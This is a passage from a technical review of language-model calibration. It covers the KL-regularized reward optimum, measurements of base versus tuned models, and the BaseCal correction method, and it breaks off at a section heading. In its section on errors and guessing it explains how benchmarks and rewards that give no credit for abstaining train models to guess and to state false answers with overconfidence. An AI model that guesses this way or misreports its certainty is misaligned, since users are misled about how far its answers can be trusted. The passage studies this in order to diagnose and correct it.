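Reward training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from a reference model $\pi_0$, typically the model as it stood when this stage began. Here we can treat $\pi_0$ as the base model. If $\pi(y)$ is the tuned model's probability for answer $y$ and $r(y)$ is the reward, the training objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} .$$

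The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $\pi_0$, written $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$. It is zero if the two models agree and positive otherwise. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, shows that this fact about the KL divergence is all we need to find the best $\pi$. Define a candidate

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

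where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta\log\pi^*(y) - \beta\log\pi_0(y) + \beta\log Z$. If we substitute this for the reward in the objective, the terms with $\pi_0$ cancel, and what remains is

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$. The ideal tuned model therefore gives each answer a probability proportional to its base probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with calculus and describes it as "tilting" the base model by the reward. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), the formula applies to rewards for both human preference and correctness, which differ only in where $r$ comes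 from.

Now take a group of questions that training cannot tell apart. On each, the base model gives one answer 0.7 and another 0.3, and it is perfectly calibrated, so the answers are right 70% and 30% of the time. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected rewards are also 0.7 and 0.3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the tuned model's odds are

$$\frac{0.7\,e^{7}}{0.3\,e^{3}} \approx 127,$$

which gives the first answer a probability of 0.992. The model has learned nothing about these questions. It has the same favourite as before, and that favourite is still right 70% of the time.

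The training does make sampled answers more accurate. The base model spreads its answers over both options, so they are right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while the tuned model's are right almost 70% of the time.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) helps explain the overconfidence. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the strength of new evidence. Here the base model supplies the prior, and $e^{r/\beta}$ takes the place of the evidence. In the example, this factor favours the first answer by $e^4$, or about 55 to 1. Evidence that strong would justify a confidence of 0.992, but the reward reflects only the 70% accuracy already included in the prior.

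The size of the effect depends on $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the tuned probability would be 0.78, and it approaches 1 as $\beta$ approaches zero. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the effect to maximizing expected reward and argues that the KL penalty only counteracts it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with the penalty, every answer with nonzero probability under the base model keeps some probability, and concludes that the model can't collapse onto a single answer. That is correct, but it does little to protect calibration, since the second answer in the example keeps a probability of only 0.008.

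Could a temperature undo the damage? To bring 0.992 back to 0.7, we need a temperature of about 5.7. But if the base probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the right temperature is about 4.6. In general, for two answers with a base probability of $p$ for the first, it is

$$T = 1 + \frac{2p - 1}{\beta\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}} .$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ this gives the following values:

| Base probability | Tuned probability | Temperature needed | Result at temperature 5.7 |
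|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.769 | 6.0 | 0.55 |
| 0.70 | 0.992 | 5.7 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.99996 | 4.6 | 0.86 |
| 0.99 | 0.9999994 | 3.1 | 0.93 |

A temperature of 5.7 removes most of the distortion in this example, but no single temperature corrects every question. The remaining error is largest where the base model was nearly certain. This fits with Kadavath and colleagues' finding that one temperature largely corrected an RLHF model's calibration. A base model could in principle do better, because it would supply the right probability for each question.

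Unlike in the example, real training may stop before the optimum, and a model trained repeatedly on the same problems can learn which answers are right, in which case some of the extra confidence is warranted. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) describes training a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters using rewards for correct math answers. The model's average confidence on competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Its accuracy improved, so this was more than sharpening, but it also became overconfident on wrong answers. When the reward is based on human preferences, it may not track accuracy at all, and some reward models penalize hedging.

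Rearranging the formula shows that $\beta\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y))$ equals the reward for $y$ minus a constant that is the same for every answer to the question. At the optimum, then, the answers with the highest reward have the largest ratio of tuned to base probability. Whether they are also more likely to be true depends on the reward.

### Errors and guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) connect calibration with chatbots' false statements. Their argument has two parts, one about pretraining and one about the tests developers use afterwards.

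The first part shows that a calibrated base model has to make errors. The intuition is simple: a model that gives the right date 60% and other dates 40% will, when we sample from it, state a wrong date 40% of the time. To prove something more general, Kalai and colleagues compare writing with judging. Imagine a test in which half of the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and the other half are plausible errors chosen at random. A base model can take this test if we count a statement as accepted when its probability exceeds $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. The model's error rate when it writes then satisfies

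$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta ,$$

where $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is its error rate on the test and $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so $|V|/|E|$ is only about 0.005. If the training data don't contain a person's birthday, nothing separates the right date from the wrong ones. The judge then fails often, and so must the writer.

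The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to accepted statements and their share of the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues argue that $\delta$ is small after pretraining, because otherwise the model could lower its loss by rescaling the probability of all accepted statements. A small $\delta$ is a weak form of calibration, since it involves a single threshold. A model that gave every string the same probability would also have $\delta = 0$.

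For facts with no pattern behind them, the bound can be used to estimate a minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method of using the share of items seen once to estimate how much remains unseen. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala had proved a simpler version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), without prompts or the option to answer "I don't know". Both results assume error-free training data, and the errors in real data should cause models to make more mistakes.

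A system can avoid errors entirely if it answers only from a database of correct answers and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". By the inequality, it would have to be badly calibrated as a model of text, because that phrase is much rarer in real documents. Making fewer false statements therefore requires some loss of calibration in this sense, and *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* describes post-training as making this trade-off.

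The second part of the argument is that tuned models still guess because most tests reward guessing. These tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is therefore worth 0.01 points on average, while admitting ignorance is worth nothing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit. If developers train and select models to do well on tests that give no credit for abstaining, the models will learn to guess.

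Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics here is trivial. The argument depends mainly on their claim about what developers optimize, which they don't test directly. It explains why a model answers when it should abstain, but such a model could still give its guesses accurate probabilities. The KL formula explains why it would repeat the same guess with near certainty. Both effects come from the same scoring, which rewards the most likely answer and gives no credit for reporting the alternatives honestly.

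Kalai and colleagues propose changing the tests to state a confidence target $t$ with each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. An answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p - (1-p)\,t/(1-t)$, which is positive only if $p > t$. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a model that is 70% sure should decline to answer.

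The reward itself can also change. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model report a confidence $q$ and subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward for correctness. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$p - \left[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)\,q^2\right],$$

which is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and then reporting its true chance. So reinforcement learning doesn't have to damage calibration if the reward includes a proper score. But this calibrates only the reported number. The reward still favours the likeliest answer every time, so the probability of the answer itself can go on rising towards 1.

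Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that teaching a model to say "I don't know" may lead it to withhold answers it could give correctly, while training it only on correct answers forces it to guess.

### Predicting text and tracking truth

In Theorem 7, an answer counts as correct if it matches the continuation in the data. This is the same as being right for quiz questions with checked answers, but on the open web an answer can match the data and be wrong, or be right and not match.

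The Great Wall of China is not visible to the naked eye from the Moon, but many people believe it is. Suppose that 80% of the training passages that address the question say it is visible. A base model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.80 matches its data perfectly and has an average loss of 0.50 on these passages. A model that gave "yes" only 0.01 would be far closer to the truth, but its average loss would be 3.69, so pretraining would push it back towards 0.80.

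Nakkiran and colleagues accept this limit and expect their theory not to cover TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because the correct answers don't match the distribution of the training text. Kalai and colleagues list repeated falsehoods under "garbage in, garbage out" and note that post-training reduces some of them. If post-training lowered the probability of "yes" from 0.80 to 0.05, the two models would differ widely, and the tuned model would be the one to trust.

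The prompt also affects the probability of "yes", because a base model estimates how a particular kind of text continues. An encyclopedia article probably repeats the myth less often than a casual forum post, so the same model can give "yes" quite different probabilities in the two settings and be well calibrated for both.

Text can also misrepresent how often things happen even when every statement in it is true. Uneventful flights rarely make the news, so a base model that continues news stories about flights will probably have them crash far more often than real flights do. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) points out that a model supplies a distribution over language, and that researchers still have to define the possible states of the world and how the language relates to them. Grouping answers by meaning can show that two sentences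 make the same claim, but not whether the claim appears in text as often as it is true.

Even for questions with reliable answers in the training data, calibration holds only on average. A model could assign 70% probability to its top answers on two topics but be right 90% of the time on one and 50% on the other. If the model can tell the topics apart, correcting each separately would lower its loss, so in theory it should be calibrated on both. Nakkiran and colleagues use this reasoning to explain how one model can be calibrated on several sets of questions at once. The reasoning doesn't apply to groups that the model cannot recognize, such as questions whose answers changed after its training data were collected.

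The theory also covers only the base model's top answer. Nakkiran and colleagues explain that calibrating the whole distribution would require a much larger family of adjustments, too large for a model to learn. A tuned model's top answer may be the base model's second- or third-ranked answer, and then the theory gives no reason to read the base likelihood of that answer as its chance of being right.

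## Side-by-side measurements of base and tuned models

Theory predicts that base models are calibrated when they answer directly, and it gives a reason to expect tuned models to be overconfident. Companies ran the first tests of both versions on the same questions, using their own models. Later tests use open models and cover many more of them.

### The first comparisons

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested base models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt listed lettered options and the model answered with a letter. But their calibration depended on the form of the question. When "none of the above" replaced one of the options, both accuracy and calibration became much worse.

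In what they call a quick experiment, Kadavath and colleagues largely repaired the calibration of an RLHF chat model, which Anthropic had trained from the same base models, by setting its temperature to 2.5. In earlier tests for gender bias, RLHF models had scored about the same as a base model run at a lower temperature. Both results suggest that RLHF training had mostly sharpened the base model's distribution. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

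OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training. Many later papers cite it, including one by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense that uses it to support the claim that post-training harms calibration even when accuracy improves. These citations usually reduce the plots to a single clause, so it's best to read the original. Other researchers can't easily repeat the measurement because GPT-4 is a closed model.

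### Six pairs on one multiple-choice test

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six tuned open models with their base versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. They ran each tuned model twice, once with the base model's plain prompt and once in its chat template, which separates the effect of training from that of the format. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to the answer's letter.

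| Model | Base accuracy | Tuned accuracy (chat) | Base ECE | Tuned ECE (plain) | Tuned ECE (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
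| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Every tuned model was more accurate but worse calibrated than its base version. On average, tuning added 0.131 to the ECE and the chat template added another 0.027, so the template explains only a small part of the difference. The Brier score also got worse in all six pairs, even though it partly depends on accuracy, which improved.

In each family, the larger tuned model had the lower ECE, but this is partly arithmetic. A model that is right 83% of the time and always 100% confident has an ECE of 0.17, while one that is right 58% of the time has an ECE of 0.42. The small Gemma model is at about this limit, so it must have put nearly all its probability on one option whether or not it was right. (The paper describes its scores as covering all four options of each question, but a model with this accuracy could reach such high values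 only if they cover the top answer alone.)

In a second test, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the models the four options one at a time and measured P(True). The base version again had the lower ECE in all six pairs, but some of the base results are less impressive than they look. The small Gemma base model had an ECE of 0.021 and a Brier score of 0.188. Since one option in four is right, a model that gave every option a 25% chance of being true would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.1875. The base model was therefore calibrated mainly because it hardly distinguished between right and wrong options. Its tuned version had an ECE of 0.655 in the chat template because it rated most options as true.

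### Open questions and three styles of answer

The largest comparison is by Nakkiran and colleagues, who measured semantic confidence on questions without listed options. They tested about 60 base and tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. The math questions came from GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2, which consists mostly of competition-level problems. The rest were trivia questions from TriviaQA and factual questions from SimpleQA that were hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

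For each model, the researchers took up to 10,000 questions from a dataset and drew 50 answers to each. The prompts asked for a word or short phrase, a complete sentence or, on the math problems only, step-by-step reasoning followed by an answer. This gave more than 650 evaluations. The researchers measured calibration with SmoothECE, a version of expected calibration error (ECE) that uses smoothing instead of separate bins.

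| Model and style | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Base, short phrase or sentence | Well calibrated on all four datasets |
| Base, reasoning first | Underconfident on both math datasets |
| Tuned, short phrase or sentence | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
| Tuned, reasoning first | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with less than a billion parameters. Among these results, a model's accuracy did not correlate with its calibration error. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improved with size, but they measured the probabilities of listed options, and the two kinds of calibration may develop differently.

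Base models were calibrated on the math datasets when they had to answer immediately and became miscalibrated when they reasoned first, as the theory predicts, so the mathematics itself did not cause the miscalibration. Nakkiran and colleagues also checked the explanation by training small add-ons to predict how five Qwen2.5 base models would answer GSM8K questions. Where an add-on predicted the distribution of answers well, the model was also well calibrated. Prediction and calibration were both poor when the models reasoned first and when the smallest model answered in full sentences.

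Mistakes by the second model, which shortened and grouped the answers, could affect the confidence scores. Some models also reasoned when the prompt asked for a short answer, so Nakkiran and colleagues removed any "short" math answer longer than about 15 characters. This filter was necessary for a fair test of direct answers, but the results for those models cover only some of their replies. Neither problem seems likely to explain a pattern that appears across four datasets and several model families.

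### The effect of each training stage

Checkpoints from different stages of post-training can show when calibration error appears. Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base model Mistral-7B-v0.1 with two Zephyr models built from it, one trained with SFT alone and the other with SFT and then DPO. The DPO model was far worse calibrated than the other two, which fits the prediction that most miscalibration arises after SFT.

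In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model, by contrast, about three quarters of the final calibration error on TriviaQA was already present after SFT. Tan and colleagues, in their paper on the BaseCal correction method, measured an ECE of 0.163 after SFT, 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 in the final model, which had also gone through reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Their calibration plots show the base model closer to perfect calibration than any of the three tuned versions.

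The two studies used different confidence scores, which may explain part of their disagreement. Nakkiran and colleagues counted how many sampled answers shared the same meaning, while Tan and colleagues averaged the token probabilities of a single answer. That average can rise just because an answer contains more predictable words, and SFT changes how a model phrases its answers. A model could therefore look more overconfident on the averaged score without giving the same answer more often.

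To test whether SFT alone harms calibration, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, applied it to three base models with no further training. They used public collections of example conversations for SFT and evaluated the models on two translated MMLU-style tests, MMLU-ProX in 29 languages and GlobalMMLU in 42. The table gives the ECE before and after SFT, averaged over languages, for two of the collections.

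| Base model | SFT data | MMLU-ProX | GlobalMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | OpenHermes | 0.040 → 0.171 | 0.051 → 0.317 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Tulu 3 | 0.040 → 0.100 | 0.051 → 0.185 |
| Mistral 7B | OpenHermes | 0.150 → 0.132 | 0.041 → 0.053 |
| Mistral 7B | Tulu 3 | 0.150 → 0.129 | 0.041 → 0.066 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | OpenHermes | 0.143 → 0.159 | 0.023 → 0.071 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tulu 3 | 0.143 → 0.163 | 0.023 → 0.073 |

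SFT raised the ECE in 10 of the 12 comparisons, but by very different amounts. On GlobalMMLU, the same OpenHermes data added 0.266 to Gemma's ECE and only 0.012 to Mistral's. Mistral's calibration improved slightly on MMLU-ProX. Its accuracy there also rose, from 23.8% to 27.5% with OpenHermes and to 31.2% with Tulu 3, so at least some of its extra confidence was justified.

The Yoruba results are the clearest sign of unwarranted confidence. The training conversations contained no Yoruba, yet training on conversations in other languages made the models more confident in Yoruba without changing their accuracy.

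SFT can therefore harm calibration without any preference training or reinforcement learning. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts calibration only on data that resemble the training data. Conversations with an assistant are quite unlike exam questions in 42 languages. Huang and colleagues offer a related explanation. They cite earlier research in which good calibration on unfamiliar data was linked to variety in a model's internal features, and fine-tuning was found to sometimes reduce that variety.

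Standard SFT often seems to make a model overconfident, but imitating example answers doesn't have to, because the effect also depends on the details of the training. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with label smoothing, which takes a tenth of the target probability from the correct token and spreads it evenly over all tokens. With smoothing, Gemma's ECE on GlobalMMLU after training on OpenHermes fell from 0.317 to 0.044, slightly below the base model's 0.051, while its accuracy stayed almost the same.

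### Cases in which tuning improves calibration

Tuning has a less consistent effect in models that also process images. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested three such models on seven sets of questions about images, before and after fine-tuning. Accuracy and average confidence generally rose. Calibration, measured by ECE, worsened on some datasets but improved more often, and it improved for all three models on MMBench, a broad test of perception and reasoning.

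| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | 0.542 → 0.741 | 0.448 → 0.757 | 0.118 → 0.075 |
| LLaVA 13B | 0.636 → 0.741 | 0.423 → 0.836 | 0.235 → 0.101 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.742 → 0.762 | 0.604 → 0.755 | 0.137 → 0.079 |

All three models started underconfident, so raising their confidence could bring it closer to their accuracy. The larger LLaVA model went from about 21 points of underconfidence to about 10 points of overconfidence, and its ECE fell by more than half. ECE can therefore fall after an increase in confidence that would make a well-calibrated model overconfident. The direction of the error matters as much as its size, but ECE doesn't record direction.

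The LLaVA results are also weak evidence about base models, because LLaVA's language component, Vicuna, had already been tuned for chat. The first stage of LLaVA's training only connects Vicuna to an image encoder, so the "before" model was a chat model with little practice at answering questions about images.

Chen and colleagues also compared models on text-only questions, and one comparison was between a base language model and a tuned model built from it. On a sample of MMLU questions, the base model, Qwen-7B, was right 42.4% of the time with an average confidence of 55.0%. The tuned model, Qwen-VL-Chat, was right 50.0% of the time with an average confidence of 59.9%, and its ECE was lower, at 0.099 compared with 0.134. The base model was the more overconfident of the two, so although base models tend to be well calibrated, each one has to be checked. The other three text comparisons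 all started from chat models, and adding image training raised the ECE in two of them and lowered it in one.

### Poor calibration with useful rankings

A poorly calibrated model's probabilities can still help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2025), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 15 chat models on multiple-choice questions. The models were consistently miscalibrated, but the lower-probability answers of those that did well on the questions were more likely to be wrong.

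Plaut and colleagues' 2024 draft describes in detail the experiment with 14 of the models. They used five sets of questions and two versions of the prompt, almost 600,000 prompts in all, and recorded the probability of the letter each model chose. Most models were clearly overconfident. Across models, accuracy correlated strongly with AUROC (0.83) but not significantly with calibration error (−0.21).

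| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.694 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.616 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 |

The weakest model's probabilities were almost useless for finding its errors, while GPT-4 Turbo ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 86% of the time (an AUROC of about 0.86). More accurate models generally had higher AUROCs, but Mixtral's was lower than that of the less accurate Llama 2 70B. AUROC also depended on the type of question. It averaged only 0.579 on WinoGrande, where a model has to work out whom or what an ambiguous word refers to, although accuracy there was similar to that on the other datasets.

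Plaut and colleagues then used the rankings to decide when a model should decline to answer. If the probabilities were calibrated, the confidence threshold could be set without any known answers, because a model that replied only when its confidence was above 90% would be wrong at most 10% of the time. With overconfident models, the threshold has to be chosen using questions with known answers, but 20 were enough. With one point for a right answer, none for declining and a two-point penalty for a wrong answer, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 1.7 to 27.0 out of a maximum of 100. GPT-4 Turbo, which made fewer mistakes, went from 60.0 to 65.2. Some of the gains for weak models are trivial, because a model with a negative score can reach zero by declining every question.

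Plaut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning distorts a model's information about its uncertainty but does not erase it. Their experiment supports the claim that tuned models have this information. But they tested no base versions, and they rely on earlier results from Kadavath and colleagues for the effect of fine-tuning. A tuned model with an AUROC of 0.855 could have a base version that scored higher or lower, so the study doesn't show how much post-training reduces discrimination.

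### Limits of the comparisons

Comparing two released models measures the combined effect of everything the developer did between them, including the data, the training method and the format of the replies. Checkpoints such as Olmo 2's separate this effect by stage, but each stage starts from the result of the previous one, so they don't show what DPO would have done to the base model without SFT. Controlled training runs like those of Huang and colleagues come closer to isolating a cause, but have so far used small models.

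Most of the questions have short answers that are easy to mark. Tan and colleagues note that their tests leave out long texts and complex reasoning. Results vary a good deal even among short factual questions. In their tests, the tuned Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.107 on MMLU and 0.526 on SQuAD, a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles. A calibration figure for a model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

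These measurements are also weak evidence about the largest current systems. The biggest models in these open pairs have about 70 billion parameters, and GPT-4, the main closed system with a published comparison, dates from 2023. Among the tuned Qwen2.5 models that Tan and colleagues tested on TriviaQA, the ECE fell from 0.341 at 7 billion parameters to 0.209 at 72 billion. Extending this trend to much larger systems would be risky, partly because models that are right more often have less room for overconfidence. Many current systems also reason at length before they answer, and when the base models in Nakkiran and colleagues' study did this, they were miscalibrated too.

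Finally, most of these studies score each model on its own top answer, so, like the theory, they don't cover the base likelihood of a tuned model's answer when the two models' top answers differ.

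## Scoring a chat model's answer with its base model

If a base model is well calibrated and its tuned version is not, an obvious correction is to take the answer from the tuned model and the confidence from the base model. Tan and colleagues presented a method that does this, BaseCal, at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026. It does not require questions with known answers. There is no theoretical guarantee that it will work, because the base model scores an answer it did not write.

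### Reading the answer with the base model

The simpler version, BaseCal-ReEval, has three steps.

1. The tuned model answers a question $x$ with the tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_T$.
2. The base model reads the same prompt followed by this answer. It writes nothing, but at each position it assigns a probability to the token that the tuned model chose.
3. The average of these probabilities is the confidence:

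$$c(x, y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} P_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}).$$

In an invented example, the tuned model gives the three tokens of its answer probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00, which average 0.99. The base model gives the same tokens 0.40, 0.95 and 0.99, which average 0.78, and this average is the BaseCal-ReEval score.

### Replacing the base model with a linear map

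BaseCal-ReEval needs a second model of the same size in memory and runs it on every answer. BaseCal-Proj avoids most of this extra memory use and computation. Before a language model predicts a token, it computes lists of numbers called hidden states (4,096 numbers each in Llama 3.1 8B), and its output layer turns the last one into logits. BaseCal-Proj learns to convert the tuned model's last hidden state into the one the base model would have computed, then applies the base model's output layer to it.

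To train the conversion, Tan and colleagues had the tuned model answer up to 10,000 questions from each dataset. Both models then read the questions and answers, which gave a pair of hidden states, $h^{\text{tuned}}$ and $h^{\text{base}}$, at every position. The training adjusts a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ to minimize the average of

$$\left\lVert W h^{\text{tuned}} + b - h^{\text{base}} \right\rVert^2$$

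and leaves both models unchanged. It uses no correct answers, only questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, $W$ and $b$ contain about 17 million numbers, or 0.2% of the size of the model. The converted states affect only the confidence score, so the tuned model's answers stay the same.

### Results on five sets of questions

Tan and colleagues tested tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Olmo 2 7B on four sets of open-ended questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions, WebQuestions and SQuAD) and on the multiple-choice test MMLU. A larger Qwen model graded the open-ended answers. The researchers checked 100 of its grades by hand and disagreed with one.

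The experiments compared BaseCal with four other scores that need no labels: the tuned model's own average token probability, P(True), stated confidence, and semantic entropy, which measures how much ten sampled answers differ in meaning. The MMLU experiments also included DACA, which fits a temperature to the base model's probabilities. One of the two BaseCal versions had the best result in 29 of 30 comparisons, counting ECE and Brier score separately. The exception was Olmo 2 on Natural Questions, where stated confidence had an ECE of 0.203, compared with 0.230 for BaseCal-ReEval.

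Averaged over all models and datasets, the ECE was 0.370 for the tuned models' own token probabilities, 0.287 for stated confidence, 0.186 for BaseCal-Proj and 0.164 for BaseCal-ReEval. The paper's main figures are reductions of 42.9% for BaseCal-ReEval and 35.3% for BaseCal-Proj relative to stated confidence, which had the lowest average ECE of the four alternatives. But the best alternative varied by model and dataset. If we use the best one in each case, including DACA, the average is 0.234 and BaseCal-ReEval's advantage shrinks to 30%.

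The ECE figures for Llama 3.1 8B show how much the benefit varies. The last column is for temperature scaling, which uses questions with known answers.

| Dataset | Tuned model's own score | BaseCal-ReEval | BaseCal-Proj | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.039 | 0.023 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.246 | 0.249 | 0.046 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.187 | 0.209 | 0.093 |
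| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.296 | 0.313 | 0.091 |
| MMLU | 0.107 | 0.038 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

On TriviaQA and MMLU, BaseCal nearly matches temperature scaling without labels. On Natural Questions it removes almost half of the error, but the remaining error is still larger than the tuned model's full error on TriviaQA. If the scores are too high at every level, an ECE of 0.246 means that answers scored at 70% are right only about 45% of the time. Someone without labels cannot directly tell whether a new set of questions is more like TriviaQA or Natural Questions.

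The remaining error could come from the base model, if it is also overconfident on these questions, or from averaging, which can hide a low-probability token. The experiments don't separate these two causes.

### Larger models and unfamiliar questions

BaseCal also worked on larger Qwen2.5 models. The table gives their ECE on TriviaQA.

| Parameters | Tuned model's own score | BaseCal-ReEval | BaseCal-Proj |
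|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.341 | 0.112 | 0.139 |
| 14 billion | 0.269 | 0.066 | 0.078 |
| 32 billion | 0.266 | 0.054 | 0.085 |
| 72 billion | 0.209 | 0.044 | 0.050 |

Tan and colleagues attribute the lower errors to the better calibration of larger base models, although Nakkiran and colleagues found that size had little effect on semantic calibration. The larger models' higher accuracy may also explain part of the trend.

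BaseCal-Proj needs training questions, so Tan and colleagues checked whether a map trained on one of the four open datasets works on the others. For Llama, average ECE differed by only 0.0005 between familiar and unfamiliar datasets. With temperature scaling, average ECE was 0.089 worse on unfamiliar datasets, because a temperature that suits a dataset where the model is usually right is too low for one where it is usually wrong.

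For Llama, labels from a different dataset were still at least as useful as the base model, even though BaseCal-Proj was more stable. Temperature scaling's average ECE on these four datasets rose from about 0.06 to somewhere between 0.15 and 0.18 when it used those labels, depending on which combinations the published average includes. BaseCal-Proj's average is about 0.20.

### Better ranking or lower confidence?

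ECE can fall because a score better separates right answers from wrong ones, or because all the scores are lower. AUROC would help distinguish these causes, but Tan and colleagues don't report it in the paper or its appendix.

Tan and colleagues do report a test of selective answering on TriviaQA, in which the model answers only if its confidence exceeds a threshold. At every threshold from 0.5 to 0.95, the accepted answers were more accurate with BaseCal-Proj than with the tuned model's own score. They take this as evidence that BaseCal-Proj identifies reliable answers better, but lower scores alone would have the same effect. Suppose a model gives 100 answers a score of 95%, of which 80 are right, and another 100 a score of 85%, of which 50 are right. At a threshold of 80%, all 200 answers are accepted and 65% are right. If we subtract 10 points from every score, only the first 100 are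 accepted and 80% are right, although the ranking hasn't changed. As Zollo and colleagues point out, accuracy at a fixed rate of abstention depends only on the ranking, so a fair test would have the model answer the same share of questions with both methods.

The published Brier scores allow a rough check. If we subtract a constant $\delta$ from every confidence score, the Brier score changes by

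$$\delta^2 - 2\delta g,$$

where $g$ is the average confidence minus the accuracy. If a model is overconfident at every level, $g$ is equal to its ECE. For Llama on Natural Questions, $g$ is then 0.453, and subtracting 0.207 from every score would bring the ECE down to BaseCal-ReEval's 0.246. The Brier score would fall from 0.388 to 0.243. BaseCal-ReEval's actual Brier score is 0.235, so it did only slightly better than a constant.

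The same calculation for all three models gives these average Brier scores:

| Questions | Tuned model's own score | Own score minus a constant | BaseCal-ReEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four open datasets | 0.380 | 0.242 | 0.240 |
| MMLU | 0.251 | 0.206 | 0.155 |

On the open datasets, uniformly lower confidence could account for nearly the whole improvement. The ranking may still have improved, since a score can rank answers better but lose the benefit by being too extreme. On MMLU, the improvement is much larger than a constant would give, so the base model's scores probably separate right answers from wrong ones better.

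Choosing a constant to subtract from the scores requires labels, so subtraction isn't an alternative to BaseCal. Estimating without labels roughly how far to lower the scores is useful in itself, but it wouldn't help a user decide which answers to check first.

### AUROC results from related experiments

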